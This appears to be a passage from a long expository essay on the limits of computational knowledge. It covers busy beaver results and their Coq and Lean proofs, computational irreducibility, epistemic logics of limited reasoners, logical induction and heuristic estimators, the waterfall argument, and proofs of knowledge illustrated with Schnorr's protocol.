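The simplest decider looks for loops. If the tape, state and position all match those at an earlier step, the machine will repeat itself forever. The same is true, under certain conditions, if the pattern comes back shifted along the tape.

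Other deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting situation but no halting ones, and that the machine can't step out of. A machine with such a set can never halt.

For instance, suppose a machine writes a 1 and moves right when it reads a 0, and halts when it reads a 1. Our set contains every situation in which the machine is reading a 0 and has only 0s to its right. The machine starts in such a situation, and each step leads to another, so it never reads a 1 and runs forever. The set also contains many situations that the machine never reaches, but they don't affect the proof.

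In slightly simplified form, the results were as follows:

| Method | Halt | Never halt |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs and a search for loops | 48,379,711 | 126,994,099 |
| Sets built from short blocks of symbols | – | 6,005,142 |
| Sets built from repeated words | – | 6,577 |
| Sets supplied in advance as certificates | – | 40 |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | – |
| Individual proofs | – | 13 |
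| Reduction to a machine already settled | – | 24 |
| Total | 48,379,894 | 133,005,895 |

Some of the certificates took weeks of computing to find, but a program can check them quickly.

The 13 machines that needed individual proofs show how misleading a long run can be. One of them, Skelet #1, takes about 5.4 × 10^51 steps to settle into a loop, and the loop is 8,468,569,863 steps long. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop with a simulator that jumps over many steps at once, because no one could have reached it by running the machine one step at a time.

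Marxen and Buntrock's machine has a shortcut too. From time to time its tape contains a single solid block of 1s, with the machine just to the left of the block and in its first state. The length of the block follows a short rule, in which k is the length divided by 3, rounded down:

- If the length is a multiple of 3, the next block has length 5k + 6.
- If it leaves a remainder of 1, the next block has length 5k + 9.
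- If it leaves a remainder of 2, the machine soon halts.

The machine starts with a block of length 0, and the lengths that follow are 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. Since 12,284 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, the machine halts. These 14 small sums replace 47 million steps, and the last sum alone replaces more than 30 million. Formulas also exist for the number of steps each sum replaces, and together they give a total of exactly 47,176,870.

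The group checked the result with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. An anonymous contributor known as mxdys completed the Coq proof in the spring of 2024. It shows that the enumeration leaves out no machine that matters and that the deciders are correct, and it includes the 13 individual proofs. Running the enumeration and deciders inside Coq takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) dates the Lean version's completion to 25 July.

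Blanchard and colleagues also report that no five-state machine halts with more than 4,098 1s on its tape. They calculated this figure with ordinary software from the list of machines that Coq had verified, so Coq didn't check the figure directly. Three independent calculations agreed.

### Six states

With six states, the same kind of enumeration produces about 33 billion machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys had reduced the number of undecided machines to 608 by 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines only once. The number was 964 on 8 September and 797 at the end of that month. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the progress to AI solvers.

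Some six-state machines do halt, but only after more steps than anyone could run. In June 2025 mxdys found the current record holder. Its number of steps is a tower of powers, 10^(10^(10^...)). The number of 10s in that tower is itself a tower of 10s, whose height is a third tower of about eight 10s. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that nobody could physically write out such a number in standard notation. We can know that this machine halts only by using rules that cover vast numbers of steps at once.

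For other machines we have rules of this kind but still don't know whether they halt. The best-known is Antihydra, which mxdys and another contributor, Racheline, analysed in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behaviour to a few lines of code. We start with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, we add 2 to the counter, and if it is odd, we subtract 1. Then we add half the number to itself, rounding the half down, and repeat. The first few rounds go like this:

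| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Counter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which requires odd numbers to have turned up more than twice as often as even ones. This looks very unlikely, because if odd and even numbers were equally common and came in random order, the counter would tend to rise by half a point per round. People have followed the sequence for 2^38 rounds, or about 275 billion, and the counter is now above 2^37. On the same assumption, the chance that it ever falls to −1 is less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000. But the numbers aren't random, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this sort have predicted that a machine would halt when it provably never does. A proof would have to deal with a pattern much like the one in the notoriously difficult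 Collatz conjecture, which also concerns a simple rule that treats odd and even numbers differently.

The mathematician Greg Kuperberg has written code that runs the sequence much faster. The last t binary digits of a number determine whether the next t numbers are odd or even, so his program can work with those digits alone and then update the rest with a single multiplication. It gets further along the sequence in the same time, but it doesn't show what happens after we stop.

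The number after n rounds is K × (3/2)^n rounded down, plus 1, where K is a constant of about 7.86. But to use this formula to find out whether a number far along the sequence is odd, we would need a huge number of digits of K, and the obvious way to get those digits is to run the sequence.

*ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (October 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, described a system that looks for rules of this kind automatically. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built it around the AI model Gemini. It found previously undocumented rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean. Nobody knows yet whether any of the 11 machines halts.

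Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly in fun since Brady was wrong about S(5), that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). But the problem does get harder as the number of states grows. There is a 25-state machine that halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would in principle tell us whether program C halts. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, Gödel's work implies that these axioms can't prove the value of S(748).

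### Is there usually a shorter way?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes have no shortcut, even when their rules are very simple. He calls these processes computationally irreducible, meaning that we can find out what they will do only by following them step by step or by doing about as much work another way.

Stephen Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, which works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. If its left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. When the row starts with a single black cell, the sequence of colours at that position, called the middle column, looks random.

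Other rules of the same type do have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. From a single black cell, this produces Pascal's triangle, with black cells for the odd numbers and white cells for the even ones. The entry in position j of row t is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every place where the binary form of j does. We can therefore work out whether any entry in row 1,000,000,000 is odd by comparing two binary numbers of at most 30 digits.

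Wolfram's claim is precise only when applied to a family of questions, because for any single cell there is a program that just prints the answer. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some families have no substantial shortcut. The theorem also applies to at least one of Wolfram's simple rules. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if we choose the starting row suitably, and in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it does so with only a polynomial slowdown. So no method can predict a cell's state after T steps for every starting row in time polynomial in the number of digits of T. But because of the slowdown, we can't rule out a method that takes, say, the cube root of T steps, which would still be a very good shortcut.

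We know much less about a rule with one fixed starting row. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in Rule 30's middle column always takes at least about n steps of work. Running the rule takes about n^2 updates, so even if the answer is yes, a considerably faster method could exist. The question was open when he announced the prize, and complexity theorists have rarely proved such limits for particular problems. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye have proposed a formal definition of irreducibility, under which any method for finding the nth state must go through something close to all the earlier ones, but defining the property doesn't prove that Rule 30 has it. Wolfram's more general principle, that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated, is stated too loosely to prove.

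It is also risky to infer that a process is irreducible just because it looks complicated. The tape of Marxen and Buntrock's machine looks irregular, yet 14 small sums account for everything the machine does. Failure to find a shortcut is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence gets stronger as more people look. We rely on this kind of evidence when we trust that factoring is hard.

Even if a process is irreducible, we may be able to prove something about its future. To know exactly what is on a machine's tape after a trillion steps, we may have to run it that far. But to know that it will never halt, we only need a set of situations that it can't leave and in which it never halts, and we can often find one without working out which of those situations the machine will be in at a given step.

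## Formal accounts of knowledge for reasoners with limited time

Logicians usually model what someone knows by listing the possibilities she can't rule out. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced this approach in 1962. Each possibility, called a possible world, is a complete way things might be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world she can't rule out.

Suppose a reasoner glimpses a die and sees only that the top number is even. She considers three worlds possible, with 2, 4 or 6 on top. She knows that the number is more than 1, because this is true in all three worlds. She doesn't know that it is 4, because this is true in only one of them. If she looks again and sees that the number isn't 6, she rules out another world and so knows more.

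### Why the model makes everyone omniscient

The model works well for dice but badly for mathematics. The number 5,801 is prime however the die lands, so "5,801 is prime" is true in all three of her worlds and in any others we might add. According to the definition, she knows it, even if she has never heard of prime numbers. By the same definition, she also knows the factors of RSA-2048, and Goldbach's conjecture if it is true.

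The same thing happens with the consequences of ordinary facts. Suppose she knows P, and P implies Q. P is true in every world she considers possible, and Q is true in every world where P is true. She therefore knows Q, however long it would take to prove it from P. This is the logical omniscience we met earlier. The argument holds whichever worlds she considers possible, so, as Halpern and Pucella (2005) point out in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, we can't avoid logical omniscience by changing those worlds.

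This problem matters in practice because computer scientists use the standard model of knowledge to study security. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* mentions eavesdroppers who can't factor large numbers. In the standard model every eavesdropper can factor them, so any code that relies on the difficulty of factoring counts as broken.

Artemov and Kuznets (2014) give a more familiar example, noughts and crosses, in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*. The rules determine how to avoid losing, so in the standard model anyone who knows the rules also knows how to avoid losing. Yet adults who know the rules sometimes lose. Logicians sometimes say that the model describes *implicit* knowledge, the information available to a person in principle. RSA-2048 already contains all the information we need to factor it, so in this sense we have always had B's output, but our question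 is what else we need in order to know it.

### Knowing what a procedure confirms

In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed an alternative called algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has a procedure that takes a statement and always finishes with the answer "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the statement exactly when the procedure answers "Yes".

Nothing in this definition stops the procedure from making mistakes, so they added a condition called soundness. A procedure is sound if it meets two requirements:

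- It answers "Yes" only to statements that are true in every world the agent considers possible.
- It answers "No" only to statements that are false in at least one of those worlds.

A sound procedure may answer "?" to any question. A mathematical statement is true in every world or in none, so a procedure for mathematics is sound if its definite answers are all correct.

For example, suppose two agents test whether a number is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. If a division leaves no remainder, they answer "No". If they have tried every prime up to the number's square root and each division leaves a remainder, they answer "Yes". The square root of 5,801 is about 76.2, and there are 21 primes below that, from 2 to 73. One agent can do up to 21 divisions, while the other must stop after 10, having reached 29.

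| Statement | Limit of 10 divisions | Limit of 21 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5,801 is prime | ? | Yes |
| 5,803 is prime | No (7 × 829) | No (7 × 829) |
| 5,767 is prime | ? | No (73 × 79) |

Both procedures are sound, but only the agent with time for 21 divisions knows that 5,801 is prime. The other agent has the same information but not enough time to use it.

This account avoids logical omniscience because a "Yes" to one statement doesn't guarantee a "Yes" to its consequences. If the agent with 10 divisions can also multiply, she can answer "Yes" to "73 × 79 = 5,767" and still answer "?" to "5,767 is composite", although the second follows from the first. We can also write down an eavesdropper's procedure and ask what she can learn from the messages she intercepts.

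We can also limit what an agent knows by listing the statements she knows, requiring her to be aware of a statement before she can know it, or letting her consider logically impossible worlds. Artemov and Kuznets illustrate each with a lost game of noughts and crosses. The player may have lost because nobody gave her a list of instructions, because she didn't think of the winning reply, because she was guarding against a position that can't arise, or, on the algorithmic account, because she can't count to three.

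But these accounts allow almost anything to count as knowledge. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that, for any finite list of statements, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the statements on the list. For some of the approaches, the proof relies on letting the agent consider no genuinely possible world, but for algorithmic knowledge it doesn't. An agent could know the statement "it is raining and it is cold" without knowing "it is raining". The basic definition also allows her to "know" that 2 + 2 = 5.

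Soundness rules out false answers, but it isn't enough for knowledge. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a procedure that answers "Yes" to it and "?" to everything else is sound. But like the one-off program that prints "yes", it gives us no reason to trust its answer. The account describes what an agent answers, but doesn't explain why some correct answers count as knowledge and others are only lucky.

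### What Ola doesn't know

In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, the philosopher Soysal accepts the idea behind the algorithmic account but thinks it is incomplete, because it connects the procedure only with how the agent answers questions and ignores that people give correct answers only if they want to. She also wants to reconcile the account with a theory on which every mathematical truth has the same content.

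According to this theory, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis defended, the content of a statement is the set of worlds where it is true. "1 + 1 = 2" and "5,801 is prime" are both true in every world, so they have the same content, and anyone who knows one seems to know the other. Stalnaker replied that mathematical ignorance is really ignorance about language. In Soysal's example, Ola doesn't know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's view, this means she doesn't know that the *sentence* "5,801 is prime" expresses a necessary truth. In worlds where "prime" means "even", the sentence is false, so there are worlds for Ola to rule out.

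However, the old problem comes back. Suppose Ola knows that the axioms of arithmetic express truths and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. The sentence "5,801 is prime" follows from the axioms by those rules, so it is true in every world where her beliefs about the axioms and the rules are correct. The standard model therefore implies that she knows that the sentence is true.

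Stalnaker's solution was to divide the mind into fragments, each with its own set of possible worlds. If we ask someone whether "dreamt" is a six-letter English word that ends in "mt", she says yes at once. But if she needs a six-letter word ending in "mt" for a crossword, she may be stuck. She has the information for one task but can't retrieve it for the other. On this view, we deduce things by combining information from different fragments.

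Soysal agrees that minds can be fragmented, but she doesn't think this explains every case. Ola might write all the axioms and rules on a sheet of paper, so that everything she needs for this one task is in front of her, and still not find a proof. Similarly, a chess player looking for a checkmate doesn't forget the rules or the position. It would be strange to say that some of the information is in another fragment. Ola lacks a quick way to get from the axioms to the theorem.

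Soysal therefore sets two conditions. In her first version, Ola knows that a mathematical sentence is true if:

1. Her information rules out every world in which the sentence fails to express the necessary truth.
2. She has an algorithm that reliably outputs "True" when someone asks her about the sentence, and it stays within some limit on time, attention and other resources.

Ola's information about the axioms satisfies the first condition for every theorem, but doesn't give her an algorithm for every theorem. If she has time for 21 divisions, she knows that 5,801 is prime, and if she has time for only 10, she needs another way to find out. Memory can be enough for knowledge. Soysal compares Ola, who can work out that 197 × 49 = 9,653, with Pars, who has memorised it from a reliable source. Both know the product, but only Ola could work out 197 × 48.

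The algorithm doesn't need to have run already, so someone who can work out 43 × 37 within the limit knows the answer before she does so. Soysal allows the limit to depend on the situation, which fits our examples of the shopkeeper and the bidder at the auction. In her final version, the algorithm must produce useful behaviour, not just the word "True", in tasks connected with the sentence, such as using it as a step in another proof.

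The reliability requirement keeps a lucky guess about Goldbach's conjecture from counting as knowledge. We judge an algorithm's reliability by how it does on a class of similar sentences, and someone who answers "Yes" to every open question in mathematics will often be wrong. But the verdict depends on which class we choose, as it did with question families, and Soysal doesn't give a general rule for choosing one.

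Some philosophers also object that mathematical ignorance doesn't feel like ignorance about what sentences mean. We understand "the smallest divisor of RSA-2048 above 1", but we can't say which number it is. Soysal leaves this objection for another occasion, though she thinks the answer lies in seeing mathematical truths as consequences of the meanings we give our axioms. Unconvinced readers can drop the part about language and keep her second condition, which provides most of the explanation for why we don't know B's output.

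### A test based on the length of proofs

Soysal's limit on resources varies with the situation, whereas Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets look for a limit that comes from the statement itself. They treat an agent as a formal system that can prove statements, including ones of the form "F is known". Such a system may be harmlessly omniscient if it can easily prove whatever it counts as known. The problem arises when a short statement that F is known corresponds to an F that is too hard to prove.

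*Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2009) turns this into a test with two versions. A system passes the weaker version if, whenever "F is known" is valid, F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the whole assertion. It passes the stronger version if an algorithm can find such a proof in polynomial time. A system that fails is logically omniscient.

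The usual logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both versions. They write "F is known" by adding only one symbol to the front of F. To pass the weaker version, a system would need a short proof of everything it can prove, including every tautology. A tautology is a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" that is true whatever values its variables take. We can show that a formula isn't a tautology by giving one set of values that makes it false, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that always works for showing that a formula is one. If every tautology had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that we can check quickly. If we could also find the proofs quickly, P would equal NP. Most theorists expect neither equality to hold.

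Artemov and Kuznets recommend a kind of logic that requires us to write "t is a justification for F", where t is a record of the reasoning, instead of just "F is known". If s justifies "F implies G" and t justifies F, then the combination s·t justifies G. The assertion includes the record, so it gets longer as the derivation does. They show that systems of this kind pass the test.

The record t is much like a certificate. Artemov and Kuznets contrast the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which anyone could repeat for centuries without getting closer to a proof, with the record that the program Coq produced for the four colour theorem. A suitable computer can use that record to reconstruct and check the proof, though a human probably can't.

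Artemov and Kuznets see this as an advantage over algorithmic knowledge, which they criticise for treating knowledge as all or nothing. The philosopher Ho Ngoc Duc had already tried to add degrees by counting the steps of reasoning an agent needs to know something. On such a scale, our second agent would need 21 steps to know that 5,801 is prime. But Artemov and Kuznets object that his system has no convenient interpretation, and that nobody has shown whether its statements are decidable.

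Their own test has limits too. It depends on how we measure proofs, and if every proof counts as length 1, the weaker version becomes trivial. A polynomial limit also doesn't determine whether one particular proof is short enough, so the test works no better for chess on an ordinary board than Cobham's axioms did. And it applies to a system of reasoning, not to a person. A child who has memorised a safe way to play noughts and crosses can avoid losing without any proof. Artemov and Kuznets attribute this to trust in whoever taught her, but most of what anyone knows about mathematics comes from such trust.

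### Putting odds on an output

In the accounts so far, an agent either knows a statement or doesn't. But we often have some idea of an output that we can't compute. For example, B's output must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and we have no reason to favour any of these, so it seems sensible to give each a probability of 25%.

Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about the result of a coin toss, but not about the result of a calculation. One of its laws is that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from any other statement, so we would have to be at least as sure of it as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, we would have to give it a probability of 0.

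Random methods can leave us uncertain about the result of a calculation. A test by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin always accepts a prime, and accepts any given composite number with a chance of at most 1 in 4 per round. The probability that a number that passes is prime also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested. Only about 1 in 1,420 of the numbers near RSA-2048 is prime. If composites passed as often as the limit allows, about 355 of them would pass one round for every prime that did, so a number that passed would have a 0.3% chance of being prime. After ten rounds the chance would be over 99.8%. In practice, most composites fail the first round. Halpern and Pucella therefore treat a "Yes" from a random method as evidence, which we have to combine with how likely the statement was beforehand.

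### Prices that nobody can beat for ever

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) seek a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Philosophers have traditionally defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. But a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for anyone who is uncertain about mathematics, as long as he has done the calculation and she hasn't. Nobody with limited time can protect herself against every such bookmaker, so Garrabrant and colleagues ask only for protection against bookmakers whose time is limited too.

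*Logical Induction* describes a market in mathematical statements, which Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, calls a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 25 cents corresponds to a probability of 25%. Every day the market publishes new prices, and a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved statements. Traders are programs that use the prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

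For example, suppose a program takes a long time to run and prints only even numbers. Each day the market sets a price for the statement that the program's output on that day's input is odd. If the price stayed around 30 cents, a trader could sell a share every day and keep the money, since no share would ever pay out. To avoid being exploited, the market must learn to set prices near 0, even though it hasn't had time to run the program on the latest inputs.

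Other guarantees follow in much the same way.

- **Prices settle down.** If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 every time.
- **The final prices obey the laws of probability.** For example, if one statement implies another, its final price can't be higher.
- **The market uses frequencies when it can't do better.** If no fast method can predict the later digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.
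- **The market never becomes certain without a proof.** If our axioms can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, its price settles somewhere strictly between 0 and $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a program can produce such prices. Like universal search, their method goes through all possible programs, but it uses them as traders and chooses prices at which they can't keep making money.

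"Logical Induction" calls its result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its program wastes computing power and doesn't choose what to think about. The guarantees concern the long run, and the known bounds on how long they take to apply are poor. A market that is a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. It could therefore price "B's output ends in 1" at 99 cents for the first 10^100 days, for no reason, and still satisfy the definition. The criterion describes good reasoning about a whole sequence of questions, but it gives no basis for deciding how far to trust today's price for a single output.

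### The best estimate in polynomial time

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took another approach in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They use a family of questions and a rule for picking among them at random, rather than a market, and they score each estimate by its squared error. If an estimator gives a statement a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.1^2 = 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.9^2 = 0.81 if it is false. An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably lower average penalty as the questions get longer.

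The discrete logarithm notation is an example where the best estimate is very simple. Nobody knows a feasible way to read its numerals. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali considered the task of guessing whether a numeral stands for a number in the lower half of the range, and proved in the 1980s that anyone who could do this noticeably better than chance could also read the numerals. So if typical numerals are infeasible to read, no fast program can do noticeably better at this task than answering "50%" every time.

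An optimal estimator's errors also show no pattern that a fast program could use. If its estimates were usually too low for numbers that passed some quick test, we could run the test and raise the estimate for each number that passed. This would reduce the penalty, so the estimator wouldn't have been optimal.

Kosoy and Appel show that we can construct such an estimator for some families if we can generate random questions together with their answers. We can do this for factoring, because we can pick two primes and multiply them. We then try many short programs on these examples and keep the one with the lowest penalty. This is another exhaustive search, so it is no more practical than Levin's. The low penalty is also only an average, so an estimator could be optimal for numbers like RSA-2048 and still do badly on RSA-2048 itself.

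### Estimates that come with arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, wants estimates that rest on reasons. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and gives an estimate that further arguments can change. It assumes that things are independent until an argument shows how they are connected.

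Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat the primality of n and n + 2 as independent, we get an estimate of about 6,250 pairs below a million. But when n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. And unless n is 3, it isn't a multiple of 3, which makes n + 2 more likely to be a multiple of 3 and so less likely to be prime. Correcting for every small prime in this way raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

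Nobody has yet found a general estimator that accepts good arguments of this kind and ignores misleading ones. In 2025 ARC published a conjecture that would support the project, about circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) strings that end in n zeros, and if the outputs were random, about 2^n of these strings would produce outputs that also end in n zeros. A circuit for which this never happens would be an astonishing coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. ARC conjectured that there is a fast checker that accepts a short explanation, not necessarily a proof, for every circuit with this property, and rejects all explanations for at least 99% of random circuits.

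Later that year ARC turned to a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate the average output of a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters) is to run it on random inputs, but each extra digit of accuracy takes about 100 times as many runs. ARC wants to calculate the average from the parameters instead, at least as accurately for the same amount of computing.

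ARC's researchers have made progress on wide networks with random parameters, but trained networks are harder. Early in 2026 they released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, whereas the networks behind today's chatbots have many billions. The largest AlgZoo network they thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also worked hard on a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but they couldn't explain it fully.

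### When a good probability falls short

Someone who assigns a probability of 25% to each possible last digit of B's output may have the best estimate possible in the time available, but she still doesn't know the digit. All the theories of estimation allow for this, because they require only that an estimate be as good as the available time permits.

A very high probability isn't always enough for knowledge either. A large prime can end in 400,000 different combinations of six digits, so we can be 99.99975% sure that B's output doesn't end in 123457, but few people would say that we know it doesn't. Philosophers make the same point about lotteries, where we don't usually claim to know before the draw that a ticket will lose. Our estimate isn't connected with B's output in the right way, since we would have been just as confident if the number had ended in 123457.

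By contrast, if a 300-digit number passes 20 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test, the outcome depends on that particular number. A composite number would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing all 20. For most purposes we can say we know the number is prime, although mathematicians call it only a "probable prime" until they have a proof.

A probability also depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. The tiny chance that Antihydra halts, for example, was calculated as if its odd and even numbers behaved like coin tosses, and it doesn't measure how likely they are to behave that way. Most of our uncertainty about Antihydra is about this assumption, and is much harder to quantify.

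If an output can be checked quickly, even an uncertain estimate can lead to knowledge. If an estimator gave us a list of a hundred numbers with a 50% chance that B's output was among them, we could check them all in seconds, and if the output was there, we would know it. Without a fast checker, we would still have to work out which number, if any, was right.

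## When a machine holds an answer it has not stated

We may find an answer that a machine hasn't printed by examining its internal states. But if we can interpret those states in any way we like, we can find every answer in every machine, and even in objects that nobody would call machines.

### A waterfall that factors numbers

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle each used a version of this point to argue that a computation has no meaning except the one an observer gives it. Aaronson calls this the waterfall argument. The water at the top of Niagara Falls can be in a vast number of states, and the laws of physics take each one to a different state at the bottom. If we label four of the states at the top 15, 35, 77 and 143, and the states they lead to 3, 5, 7 and 11, then the waterfall finds the smallest prime factor of each number, though with other labels it plays chess.

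We could label a fifth state at the top "RSA-2048". The state it leads to at the bottom would then stand for B's output, so in this sense the waterfall already contains that output. But to label the bottom state correctly, we would first have to factor RSA-2048.

Aaronson asks how we would use a waterfall to choose a chess move. We would need a fast program that translates a chess position into a state of the water at the top, and the resulting state at the bottom into a good move. He thinks any such program would almost certainly work out the move without help from the water. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs about the same time and memory but no waterfall.

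Complexity theorists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. They wanted to count a problem among the hardest if a translator program could use a solution to it to solve every other problem in P. But a translator that can run for any polynomial time can solve the other problems without that solution, so every problem in P would count as one of the hardest. Theorists therefore use a weaker translator, often one with only about log n bits of working memory for a question of n bits, which isn't enough to copy the question. Aaronson thinks we should treat waterfalls the same way. The claim that a waterfall and a chess program carry out equivalent computations means something only if the translator is too weak to compute the chess moves itself.

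For some questions, even a polynomial-time translator is probably too weak to find the answer itself. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer. If a fast, general-purpose program could get the factors of any 600-digit number out of some device, we would have good reason to think the device had supplied them.

### Proving that you have a secret

Cryptographers have made this idea precise because they often need to test whether someone has a secret. *QMA-hardness of Consistency of Local Density Matrices with Applications to Quantum Zero-Knowledge* (Broadbent and Grilo, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who wants to log in to an online service without revealing her credentials. Proving only that valid credentials exist would not show that she has them. Similarly, everyone accepts that RSA-2048 has two prime factors, but a proof that they exist would not show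 who knows them.

In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) consider a prover who exchanges messages with a verifier. Both have a question x, and the prover claims to have a certificate for it. After the exchange, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The prover counts as knowing a certificate if her program "can be modified" to output one.

An extractor does the modifying. It can run the prover's program from any point in a conversation, as often as it likes, and see what message comes next. It has x but not the prover's private data. The verifier's procedure has *knowledge error* κ if it meets two conditions. First, there must be a prover who can convince the verifier every time. Second, there must be a constant c and a single extractor that works for every prover and every x that has a certificate. If a prover convinces the verifier with a probability p that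 is greater than κ, the extractor must output a certificate within an average of at most

|x|^c / (p − κ)

steps, where |x| is the length of x.

For example, suppose κ is 1/2. If the prover always succeeds, the limit is 2·|x|^c steps. If she succeeds 60% of the time, it is 10·|x|^c, and at 51% it is 100·|x|^c. At 50% or below, the definition sets no limit, because someone with no certificate might do as well by luck. Earlier definitions required an extractor only for provers who succeed fairly often, so they did not cover provers whose chance of success shrinks quickly as the questions get longer.

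Bellare and Goldreich also put no limit on the prover's computing power, so the prover can know things that we couldn't work out in any feasible time.

### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Claus Schnorr published a well-known proof of knowledge in 1989. We can follow it using a notation like the one we borrowed from cryptography earlier. The numeral for 0 is 1, and each later numeral is double the one before it, minus 23 if the result is more than 23. The numerals for 0 to 10 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12, and then they repeat.

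There are 11 numerals, so we calculate with the numbers they stand for modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. If we multiply two numerals and keep the remainder after dividing by 23, we get the numeral for the sum of their numbers. For instance, 4 stands for 2 and 8 stands for 3. Multiplying 4 by 8 gives 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, the numeral for 5.

Alice's secret is 7, and she has published its numeral, 13. To convince Bob that she knows the secret, she does the following:

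1. She picks a random number, 3, and sends Bob its numeral, 8.
2. Bob sends back a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 2.
3. Alice multiplies her secret by the challenge and adds her random number. This gives 2 × 7 + 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, so she replies 6.
4. Bob checks the reply using only numerals. He works out 8 × 13 × 13 = 1,352, which leaves a remainder of 18 when he divides by 23. Since 18 is the numeral for 6, he accepts.

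An extractor with access to Alice's program can save the program's state after the first step, get the reply to the challenge 2, then restore that state and send the challenge 5. The program reuses the same random number, so it calculates 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 and replies 5.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | 8 | 8 |
| Challenge | 2 | 5 |
| Reply | 6 | 5 |

The random number cancels when we subtract one run from the other. The challenge went up by 3 and the reply went down by 1, which is the same as going up by 10 modulo 11. So 3 times the secret is 10 modulo 11. The only number from 0 to 10 that fits is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11.

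Bob can't do this, because Alice picks a new random number for every conversation. A single conversation gives him nothing he couldn't have made up. He could choose the challenge 2 and the reply 6 first, then work out that the opening message has to be 8.

Someone who doesn't have the secret can try the same trick on Bob by guessing his challenge in advance. She will succeed once in 11 attempts on average, so the knowledge error is 1/11. Anyone who succeeds more often than that must be able to answer at least two challenges after some opening messages, which is enough for the extractor to recover the secret.

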